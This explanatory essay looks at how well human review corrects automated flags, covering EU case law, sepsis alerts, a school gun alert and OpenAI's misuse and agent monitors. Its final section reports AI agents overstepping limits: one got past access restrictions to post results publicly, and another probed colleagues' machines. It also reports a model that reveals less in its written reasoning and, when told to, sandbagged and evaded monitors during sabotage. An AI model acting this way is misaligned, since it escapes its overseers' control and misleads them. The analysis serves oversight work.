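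Such a score is therefore unlawful unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. People must then at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. According to the CJEU, a law that authorises such scoring must also require whoever uses it to correct inaccurate data and keep the risk of errors low.

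The case concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it doesn't settle what happens when a benefit office produces and uses its own flags. But the same reasoning easily applies there. If caseworkers approve nearly every flag, their approval hardly makes the decision a human one. The judges didn't say what percentage of scores someone must follow before they are drawing strongly on them, but Allegheny County's hotline workers, who overrode about a third of the mandatory labels, would probably count as deciding for themselves.

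If a court judged how automated a system is only by how often staff follow its flags, it would find an accurate system more automated than an inaccurate one whose flags staff often reject. Staff may accept 95% of flags because they never read the files, or because 95% of the flags are right.

### The reviewer has information that the system lacked

In the earlier example, screening 100,000 people produced 900 true flags and 1,980 false ones. If a reviewer wrongly clears 10% of the true flags, or 90 people, how much good she does depends on how many false flags she clears.

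| | True flags upheld | False flags upheld | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 1,980 | 31% | 90% |
| Reviewer has new information and clears 80% of false flags | 810 | 396 | 67% | 81% |
| Reviewer sees only the same faulty data and clears 20% | 810 | 1,584 | 34% | 81% |
| Reviewer clears 10% of all flags at random | 810 | 1,782 | 31% | 81% |

All three reviewers lose the same 90 real cases. With new information, the loss buys a large improvement in precision, and with the same faulty data it buys three percentage points. A short formula explains the difference. If m is the share of true flags the reviewer drops and c the share of false flags she drops, then

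odds after review = odds before review × (1 − m) / (1 − c)

The informed reviewer multiplies the odds that a flag is right by 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. The reviewer with the same data multiplies them by 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1. When m and c are equal, the fraction is 1 and the review's only effect is to lose real cases.

Clearing 80% is realistic for some work, since the EU's passenger units dropped about that share of all their matches. Nobody knows how many real offenders were among those they dropped. Even at 80%, a third of the people the office acts against (396 of 1,206) are innocent.

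The strongest objection to the premise that reviewers can catch wrong flags is that they usually read the same records that caused the flag. If the payroll file credits Jansen with a stranger's wages, the caseworker will see those wages when she opens his file, and reading it more carefully won't reveal the error. She needs a source that doesn't depend on the payroll file, and the obvious one is Jansen. An office can answer the objection and make the premise true by giving reviewers a phone, a second database or a payslip.

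### The reviewer can reject the flag

At 20 minutes each, 2,880 flags take 960 hours to review. Suppose the office has staff for only half of those hours. The informed reviewer reads 1,440 files properly and accepts the other 1,440 flags without reading the files. She upholds 855 true flags and 1,188 false ones, so precision falls from 67% to 42%, although the log records a human decision in every case.

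In *The Future of the European Security Architecture* (2023), edited by Brouwer, Guild and colleagues, Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula doubt that officials will meaningfully review thousands of false matches from passenger screening. They also point to research on "selective adherence", in which reviewers agree more readily with a system when its output fits their existing prejudices.

Selective adherence can make a fair system unfair. Suppose the 1,980 false flags fall equally on two groups, and the reviewer clears 80% of them for one group but only 40% for the other. That leaves 198 false flags standing against the first group and 594 against the second. Her overall clearance rate of 60% looks respectable, so the office will notice the disparity only if it breaks the rate down by group.

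A reviewer may also lack the authority to override a flag. An ETIAS official must refuse a traveller whose passport is listed as stolen in the Schengen database, even if the official doubts the entry.

Employers control the conditions of human review, since they set the caseload, train the staff and decide who may reject which flags. But giving staff more time per flag costs money, and employers usually bought the system to save staff time.

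### The office learns from the errors

Clearing a flag doesn't correct the record behind it. Suppose a wrong entry triggers a flag against the same woman every month, and each month a different reviewer, working independently, has an 80% chance of clearing it. Over six months, the chance that at least one reviewer wrongly upholds it is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. Even though each reviewer is usually right, most people in her position will have a flag wrongly upheld within half a year unless someone corrects the entry or at least leaves a note on the file.

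In practice, when a reviewer finds an error, the people who maintain the data often don't hear about it, as happened when UK border staff lost their usual way of getting watchlist entries corrected. An office that defends its flags by citing human review has to show that corrections reach the data, even if defenders can call this problem a failure of administration. Few offices publish evidence of this.

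### The ruling on passenger records

Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's passenger-record law in 2017, and the case went to the CJEU. The group argued that a scheme with such a high error rate couldn't be necessary. Forget (2025) recounts the case from the group's side in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation*. She reports that the judge in charge of preparing the case was particularly worried at the hearing about the number of false positives.

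The CJEU (2022) nevertheless upheld the scheme. The judges accepted that false positives limit its suitability, but observed that it had already identified passengers who posed a risk. They wrote that the scheme's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people.

The judges attached conditions to the review they had relied on so heavily. A passenger unit may pass on a match only if reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime remains after its review. Reviewers must have clear, objective criteria, and the unit must document what they do. The police may not take a decision that significantly affects someone only because the software matched them, and if the reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, they must prefer the reviewer's. Units must also write rules that count circumstances in a passenger's favour as well as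 against, and revise those rules based on experience to reduce false positives.

The judges also ruled out systems that change their own criteria or weights without human intervention or review. They reasoned that if a reviewer can't tell why a program produced a match, the reviewer can't check it and the passenger can't challenge it. Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls the ruling a de facto ban on machine learning, while Thönnes and Vavoula think its exact scope is debatable. The ruling's wording might allow a learned score if its weights stay fixed until someone has reviewed them, but the reasoning about opacity would still count against a score built from hundreds of decision trees.

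These conditions are demanding and cover three of the four premises fairly well, but they do much less to ensure that the reviewer has information the software lacked. The judges acknowledged that the analysis runs on unverified data, but they relied mainly on reviewers to catch the resulting errors. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) criticises the judges for overlooking poor data and automation bias, and for prescribing safeguards without explaining how to make them work.

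Thönnes and Vavoula object that the judges never said how many false positives would be too many and never addressed the low base rate, although it had come up at the hearing. They question whether procedural safeguards alone can make up for the low base rate. In *A Directive altered beyond recognition* (2022), Thönnes adds that the judges upheld indiscriminate surveillance and that some of the limits they imposed have no basis in the directive's text.

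The judges were also inconsistent about independence. They would not let passenger units approve police requests for stored data because, as Kuşkonmaz explains, the units take part in investigations, yet the same units review their own software's matches.

Passengers' right to object is meant to catch errors that reviewers miss. The judges said that passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work, and that a court must be able to examine those criteria. Karaiskou and Vavoula examined the comparable rights in ETIAS and the EU's visa database in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*. They conclude that these rights look complete on paper but prove insufficient, partly because a refused traveller is abroad and will struggle to get information or a specialised lawyer.

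### The AI Act and the UK's 2025 law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires suppliers of systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and disregard the system's output. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative.

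That last qualification could matter a lot for upstream data, because a city chooses which payroll file to load but doesn't control how a bakery's bookkeeper fills in the return. The Act also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so Jansen's wage rule would probably fall outside it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

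The UK, by contrast, has loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now use software alone to make most decisions that significantly affect people, as long as they tell the person and let them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

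The Act settles one point that the older wording left open. A decision counts as solely automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Profiling includes the automated assessment of a person's movements, so a scheme like HMRC's first rollout would be a good test. A member of staff suspended each payment, but had so little evidence besides the travel match that a court could reasonably ask what that person had contributed. If the court found no meaningful contribution, the safeguards would apply, and they would have helped those families more than the staff member's approval did.

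### Whether oversight duties excuse faulty tools

Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, thinks that laws of this kind do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He also found that, by assuming people can, the policies let governments use faulty tools with an official safeguard attached and blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. The findings on bail judges and ICE's officers support his first point.

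Defenders of human review answer that removing it would be worse. They can point to the hotline workers in Allegheny County, the matches that passenger units discard, and Robodebt, which ended staff checks of payslips.

Green would require an agency to show first that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. The public should then be able to examine that case before the agency goes ahead. Legal challenges can also bring outside scrutiny. Karaiskou and Vavoula note that the UK government withdrew a tool that sorted visa applicants by perceived risk after campaigners brought a legal challenge over discrimination.

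So the comparison needs a third option, no screening at all. The next table shows the total harm for the example of 100,000 people, counting each false flag the office acts on as one unit.

| | A miss is nine times as bad as a false flag | A miss is as bad as a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Screening, acting on every flag | 2,880 | 2,080 |
| Screening, reviewer has new information | 2,106 | 586 |
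| Screening, reviewer sees only the same data | 3,294 | 1,774 |

A reviewer with new information gives the best result in both columns, so the defenders are right about such a reviewer. Green's criticism applies to the bottom row. In the right-hand column, which might describe an office that stops people's rent money, a reviewer with the same faulty data lowers the harm from 2,080 to 1,774. The office could truthfully report that human review had made its system safer, but it would still be doing more harm than if it had never switched the system on.

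In the left-hand column, screening is worth having whoever reviews the flags, but the reviewer with the same data makes it worse. She clears 396 innocent people who were falsely flagged, but she also dismisses 90 real cases, which at nine to one count as much as 810 false flags. That office would do better to act on every flag, provided the action is as mild as the ratio implies, such as a phone call to the tenant.

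These figures are invented and leave out the reviewers' wages, but they show that Green and the defenders disagree less about people than about what the alternative is.

### When review is a real safeguard

The office has to wait for the reviewer before acting on a flag. If it can't wait, as when a bank must freeze a payment to someone under sanctions, it can put a time limit on the freeze, so that it ends unless a person has confirmed the match. The payment then doesn't stay frozen just because the reviewer is too busy to check it.

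A reviewer also needs to be able to find facts that would justify dismissing a flag. For each rule, the office could list those facts and where to look for them. For the wage rule, the list might be back pay, a typing error by the employer and confusion with someone of the same name, all of which a call to the tenant or the employer could reveal. If nobody can complete the list for a rule, reviewers have no basis for dismissing its flags.

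The office can work out how good the review must be before it starts. In the example, losing 90 real cases costs 9 × 90, or 810 units, so the review does better than acting on every flag only if

1,980 × c > 810

which means that reviewers must clear at least 41% of the false flags. Planted cases or a random audit will show whether they do. If they fall short, the office has to give them better information or stop the review and change what a flag leads to. It should check the figure for different groups of people as well, because of selective adherence.

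Reviewers tend to run out of time when the number of flags rises. An office that fixes the minutes per case can respond only by raising the threshold for a flag or hiring more reviewers. If it fixes the number of cases each reviewer must complete instead, reviewers will end up clicking through cases without examining them properly. Rejecting a flag should take no more effort than accepting it, and no rule should oblige a reviewer to act on an entry she can show is wrong.

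Finally, someone must be responsible for correcting the source record, and someone must have the power to stop the system. HMRC kept opening enquiries after the problem was clear. It could have set a limit in advance, for example by deciding to open no new cases once staff had found more than half of the completed ones eligible. Because easy cases close first, a limit like this will sometimes stop a system that is working. A pause of a few weeks does little harm by comparison, since HMRC can still check an emigrant family's claim afterwards.

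## AI monitors in hospitals, schools and AI services

HMRC's staff knew that a flag had been raised because travel records showed no return journey. With many newer systems, nobody can identify the cause that precisely. Hospitals use software trained on old charts to predict which patients are likely to get worse. Some schools use software trained on pictures to detect guns, and AI companies use models to check users' conversations and the logs of other AI systems.

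### When nobody can read the rule

The learned score for the eight tenants had four weights, and a caseworker could have added them up by hand. Models that recognise images or read text can have billions of weights. A reviewer may see the score and the picture or text behind it, but no stated condition that she could check against a payslip. Because an office doesn't know which facts raised such a flag, it can't easily list the facts that would justify dismissing it, so the reviewer has to judge the case itself.

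A learned model can also get worse without anyone changing it. Its designers fitted its weights to the data they had, and the patterns in that data may no longer hold when the people or the records change, which engineers call input drift. Written rules have the same weakness, but someone who reads a rule can see why it has stopped working. An office that uses a learned model may discover the problem only by comparing flags with outcomes.

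Someone still picks the score at which an AI monitor raises a flag, and a person usually still decides what to do about it.

### Sepsis alerts and doctors' suspicions

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals have good reason to screen every patient for it. In 2018, Epic Systems, a company that sells patient-record software, released a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. The model used logistic regression, like the tenant score. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more raised an alert. A hospital committee had chosen that threshold from Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

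*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had already adopted the model. The usual measure for such models is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. According to a later summary in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), the model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the alert threshold,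 and 12% of its flags were correct.

The model's measured accuracy depends heavily on which of its scores are included. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) calculated it in three ways, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

| Scores that count | AUC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
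| Only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the definition and before doctors began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The researchers counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that doctors had begun to act. A blood culture looks for bacteria, and a high lactate level suggests that organs are short of oxygen. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one such order came before the patient met the definition. The model's early flags had a precision of 5%, which is about as good as picking patients at random, since sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all stays.

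The probable explanation is that the model's scores reflected doctors' suspicions. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order goes into the chart, and antibiotics were among the model's inputs. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, told reporters that some of the data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. Researchers call this label leakage. Part of the drop may have occurred simply because a patient's chart contains fewer test results early in a stay.

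The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) points out that a flag is unlikely to make a difference if it comes after the doctor has acted. It could also mislead her. Suppose she has a weak hunch and orders a blood culture to be safe. If the order raises the score, the alert will look like independent support for her hunch, although it contains nothing she didn't already know.

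Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. Dutta and colleagues describe a study of this kind, which found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis in hospital after a hospital introduced the alerts. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who were watching for sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate even if no patient did better.

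### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a revised model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Epic counted 731 hospitals using it by August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To make the results comparable, they set the threshold in each system so the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the study.

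| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of visits without sepsis flagged | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before doctors began to act | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The revised model relies less on the doctors' suspicions. Its AUC fell by no more than 0.03 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors acted. For the cases it caught, the median warning before doctors acted ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours in Michigan. At the same sensitivity, the original model's precision was only 7% to 14%.

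Even so, about three-quarters of the flags were wrong in the best of the four systems. The model flagged twice the share of visits without sepsis in Oregon as it did at Emory, but its precision was about the same in both because sepsis was nearly twice as common in Oregon. The thresholds also differed so much that a hospital can't safely copy another's. The researchers used a threshold of 37 at Emory, where a threshold of 14 would have flagged many more patients.

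The 60% also leaves out patients who met the definition of sepsis in the first hour without a blood count result. The researchers excluded them because the model needs that result to give a reliable score in the first hour. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory. If we count them as misses, sensitivity falls to 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory.

Because the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, one patient can also set off many alerts. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that starts within the next 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which means fewer alerts and may reduce alert fatigue, but doesn't make any alert more accurate.

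Testing a system already in use weakens these results. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ damage and doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt doctors to take those steps, making the alert more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change when the hospitals introduced the new model and doctors were already receiving alerts from the old one.

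Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the revised model on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals with the scores hidden from doctors. At a threshold of 9, chosen to balance sensitivity against false flags, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases. It flagged 21% of all visits, and 11.4% of its flags were right. Under two other standard definitions of sepsis, 6.8% and 5.9% of flags were right. The definition of a true case therefore changed the measured share of correct flags by a factor of about two, as it can for bank alerts.

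They also found little or no loss of accuracy before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics. But before the first lactate test, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under the definition used to train the model. An AUC of 0.75 is still much better than chance, but the drop suggests that the new version may still have some of the old problem.

Neither study can show whether the model finds patients whose sepsis doctors would have missed altogether, the patients an alert could help most. A patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't meet the study's definition of sepsis, so a flag on her would count as false. To find such patients, a hospital would need doctors to review the charts of some flagged but untreated patients. Testing whether the alerts save lives would require a trial comparing patients whose doctors receive the alerts with patients whose doctors don't.

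### Drift in the hospital's data

A model's inputs can change as soon as it is moved to a different hospital. Epic's original sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Hospitals can refit the new version to local patients, which is a reasonable response.

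But patients at one hospital also change over time. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the news site STAT, which found that the predictive value of a sepsis algorithm, fitted to patients from before the COVID-19 pandemic, dropped significantly as the pandemic changed the mix of patients.

Dutta and colleagues checked the revised model's accuracy week by week and found no drift, but their test lasted less than six months and they had trained the model on patients from the year before. For early warning of drift, a hospital can track the daily share of patients above the threshold and the share with missing test results. A sudden jump in either doesn't prove that the model has become less accurate, but it is a reason to check a sample of charts. Staff should also check samples at regular intervals, even without a jump,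 because the meaning of a test result can change while its average stays the same.

### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

A doctor who dismisses a sepsis alert is often the person who would have acted on it. In Baltimore County, Maryland, some people dismissed a gun alert, but others acted on it and armed police came.

The county's schools run weapons-detection software from Omnilert on more than 7,000 cameras. When the software finds something that looks like a gun, it sends an alert to the school system's safety staff, who validate or cancel it. They call the police only if they validate it. Other administrators also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only for information.

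On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged an unarmed 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | The software issued an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a school-safety official with the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
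| 7:17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The student told a local television station that about eight police cars pulled up and officers got out pointing guns at him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. They searched him and found nothing.

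Most news reports said the software had mistaken a student's crisp packet for a gun. Maryland's inspector general for education later concluded that the perceived threat was the movement of the student's hand, not the packet, The Baltimore Banner reported. The school system says that all alerts are based on objects. Explanations of a learned model's alerts are usually reconstructions, because the software doesn't output a reason that investigators could compare with the picture.

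The student is Black, and his family suspected that the flag was biased. The inspector general also found no bias, but one false flag is too little evidence to show whether the software is biased. Investigators would need to know how often it wrongly flags students of different races.

Three trained reviewers looked at the alert and reached the right answer within two minutes. But administrators were also sent a notice "for awareness", which let the principal act on the alert without going through the reviewers. The official account doesn't explain why the principal reported the alert 11 minutes after the reviewers had cancelled it. Perhaps the principal had seen the alert but not the cancellation.

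The message also sounded more certain by the time it reached the officers. The software had flagged a possible match for trained staff to check, but the officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. They seem to have had no way of knowing that their own department's school-safety official had already rejected the match.

The county's remedies are mostly reminders. Annual safety training will cover the purpose of the notices, administrators should report any concerns to the head of school safety, and the police will remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. These steps should help, but they depend on a frightened principal remembering the training. A more reliable system would alert administrators only after the safety staff had validated the alert. If the schools want everyone notified early, a cancellation could replace the alert on the principal's screen, and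 the police dispatcher could check the alert's current status before sending officers.

A few weeks later, an Omnilert alert also sent police to Parkville High School, where they found no weapon, according to WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Two incidents aren't enough to calculate a false-alert rate, and the school system's statement doesn't include the number of alerts. Councilman Julian Jones, who had asked for a review, said officials showed him cases in which the software had helped prevent harm.

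Most alerts will probably be false even if the software is very good. Suppose each of the 7,000 cameras produces one false alert every ten years. That makes 700 false alerts a year, or about two a day. If the cameras also catch five real guns a year, precision is 0.7%. Such a system could be worth running if trained staff check each picture within two minutes and nobody acts before they do, but it would be dangerous if every alert brought armed officers.

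### OpenAI's misuse flags and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Harm can also occur even when a flag is right and a reviewer agrees with it. AI companies scan chatbot use for signs of fraud, violence and other misuse. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, may first warn a user. Continued violations can lead to restrictions or a permanent ban, according to OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account*. Reviewers also have to decide whether to report threats to life to the police.

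Police allege that in February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, injured about 25 and then killed herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI's systems had flagged her account in June 2025, and the company had banned it without telling the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. After the automated flag, human reviewers considered whether the account had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that a referral required at the time.

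The process therefore had separate thresholds for a ban and a referral, and the account met only the first. A higher threshold for referral makes sense because a mistaken referral may send police to someone's home, which is worse than losing access to a chatbot. But OpenAI's threshold depended on what users chose to type. The company has since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. O'Leary says the company made this change several months before the letter and would refer the same account today.

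That statement shows that the new threshold would catch this case, but not how many harmless users it would catch. Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers examine 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five belong to people who will attack someone. A strict test would refer 50 accounts to the police, including one of the five, and a looser test would refer 1,000, including four. The looser test would find three more attackers, but it would also give the police the names of 947 more people who would not have hurt anyone. By the cut-off calculation used for the housing allowance, switching to the looser test is worthwhile if missing an attacker does more than about 316 times the harm of a needless referral.

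Many people would accept that ratio for a mass shooting if a referral led to a careful conversation, but they might not if it led to an armed response like the one at Kenwood High School. The choice also depends on whether the police can do anything useful with the information. Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack, although it would have given the police about eight months' notice.

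OpenAI tries to detect banned users who open new accounts, but it learned of the attacker's second account only after her name became public. It then gave that account to the police. A ban may stop someone from using one account for harm, but the company also learns nothing more from that account. If a reviewer bans someone and the company fails to detect their return, the ban leaves it knowing less about the person it was worried about.

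O'Leary promised better detection of returning users, a direct contact for Canadian police and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary also committed OpenAI to work on transparency about its reports to the police, but the letter gives no figures for flags, bans or referrals. With those figures, and police feedback on which referrals proved useful, outsiders could begin to judge whether the new threshold is good.

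### Monitoring AI agents

Some AI systems now work as agents, carrying out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. Developers screen these agents much as banks screen payments. A monitor, often itself a language model, reads a record of the agent's actions and flags behaviour that breaks an instruction or a safety limit.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why checking one action at a time wasn't enough for an internal model built to work for hours or days. In one test, the model had instructions to share results only on an internal channel, but it got past restrictions on outside access and posted them on a public site. In other cases, each step looked acceptable by itself, but the sequence was leading to a result nobody would have approved. Banks face the same difficulty when a series of small transfers adds up to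 something no single transfer would reveal.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who reviews what happened and lets the work continue if the flag was false. The user can see the record and knows what she asked for, which helps her review the flag. But she also wants the task finished, so she has a reason to click "continue". OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often. It hasn't said what share of the interruptions were false.

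OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the agent explored other machines on the network without good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees.

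This test is sensible, but like the IRS's filters, it relies on cases people have already found. Staff could also look for new kinds of misbehaviour by reading a random sample of the runs the monitor had cleared.

Many monitors also use the agent's chain of thought, the intermediate steps a language model may write out before acting. These steps can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, and they can explain an action that looks harmless. But this means the monitored system produces part of the monitor's data. If its reasoning leaves out the relevant facts, the monitor has less evidence, however well it interprets the text.

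OpenAI reported a change of this kind when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. The company's tests of "monitorability" measure the amount of such information, according to a passage from the model's technical report quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The technical report calls the decrease "substantial", as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes.

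OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as a sign of better behaviour, which is plausible, but there would also be fewer flags if the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. The next table uses invented numbers to show how either explanation could produce the same number of flags.

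| | Runs with serious misbehaviour | Share the monitor catches | True flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Newer model behaves better | 50 | 80% | 40 |
| Newer model behaves the same but reveals less | 100 | 40% | 40 |

Starling Bank's short queue of sanctions alerts could be read in the same two ways. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra behaves better, including separate tests of whether it respects security limits and stays within the scope of its task. OpenAI also says that its findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to avoid detection. In those tests, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage. That Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to weakens the flag count as evidence of better behaviour, although it doesn't show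 that Astra hides misbehaviour in ordinary work.

Some outside researchers worry more about where Astra's design could lead than about Astra itself. Press reports said that Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that repeats some of its internal processing and so may do more of its work without writing it down. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning open to monitors.

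OpenAI says keeping reasoning readable remains a core aim of its research. It now monitors all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools, despite the computing power this takes, and it accepts that developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought. One source of evidence is records that the agent doesn't write, such as a server's log of who connected to it. A developer could also plant runs with known misbehaviour and compare how many the monitor catches with and without the written reasoning. If it catches far fewer without the reasoning, its performance on the next model will depend on how informative that model's reasoning is.
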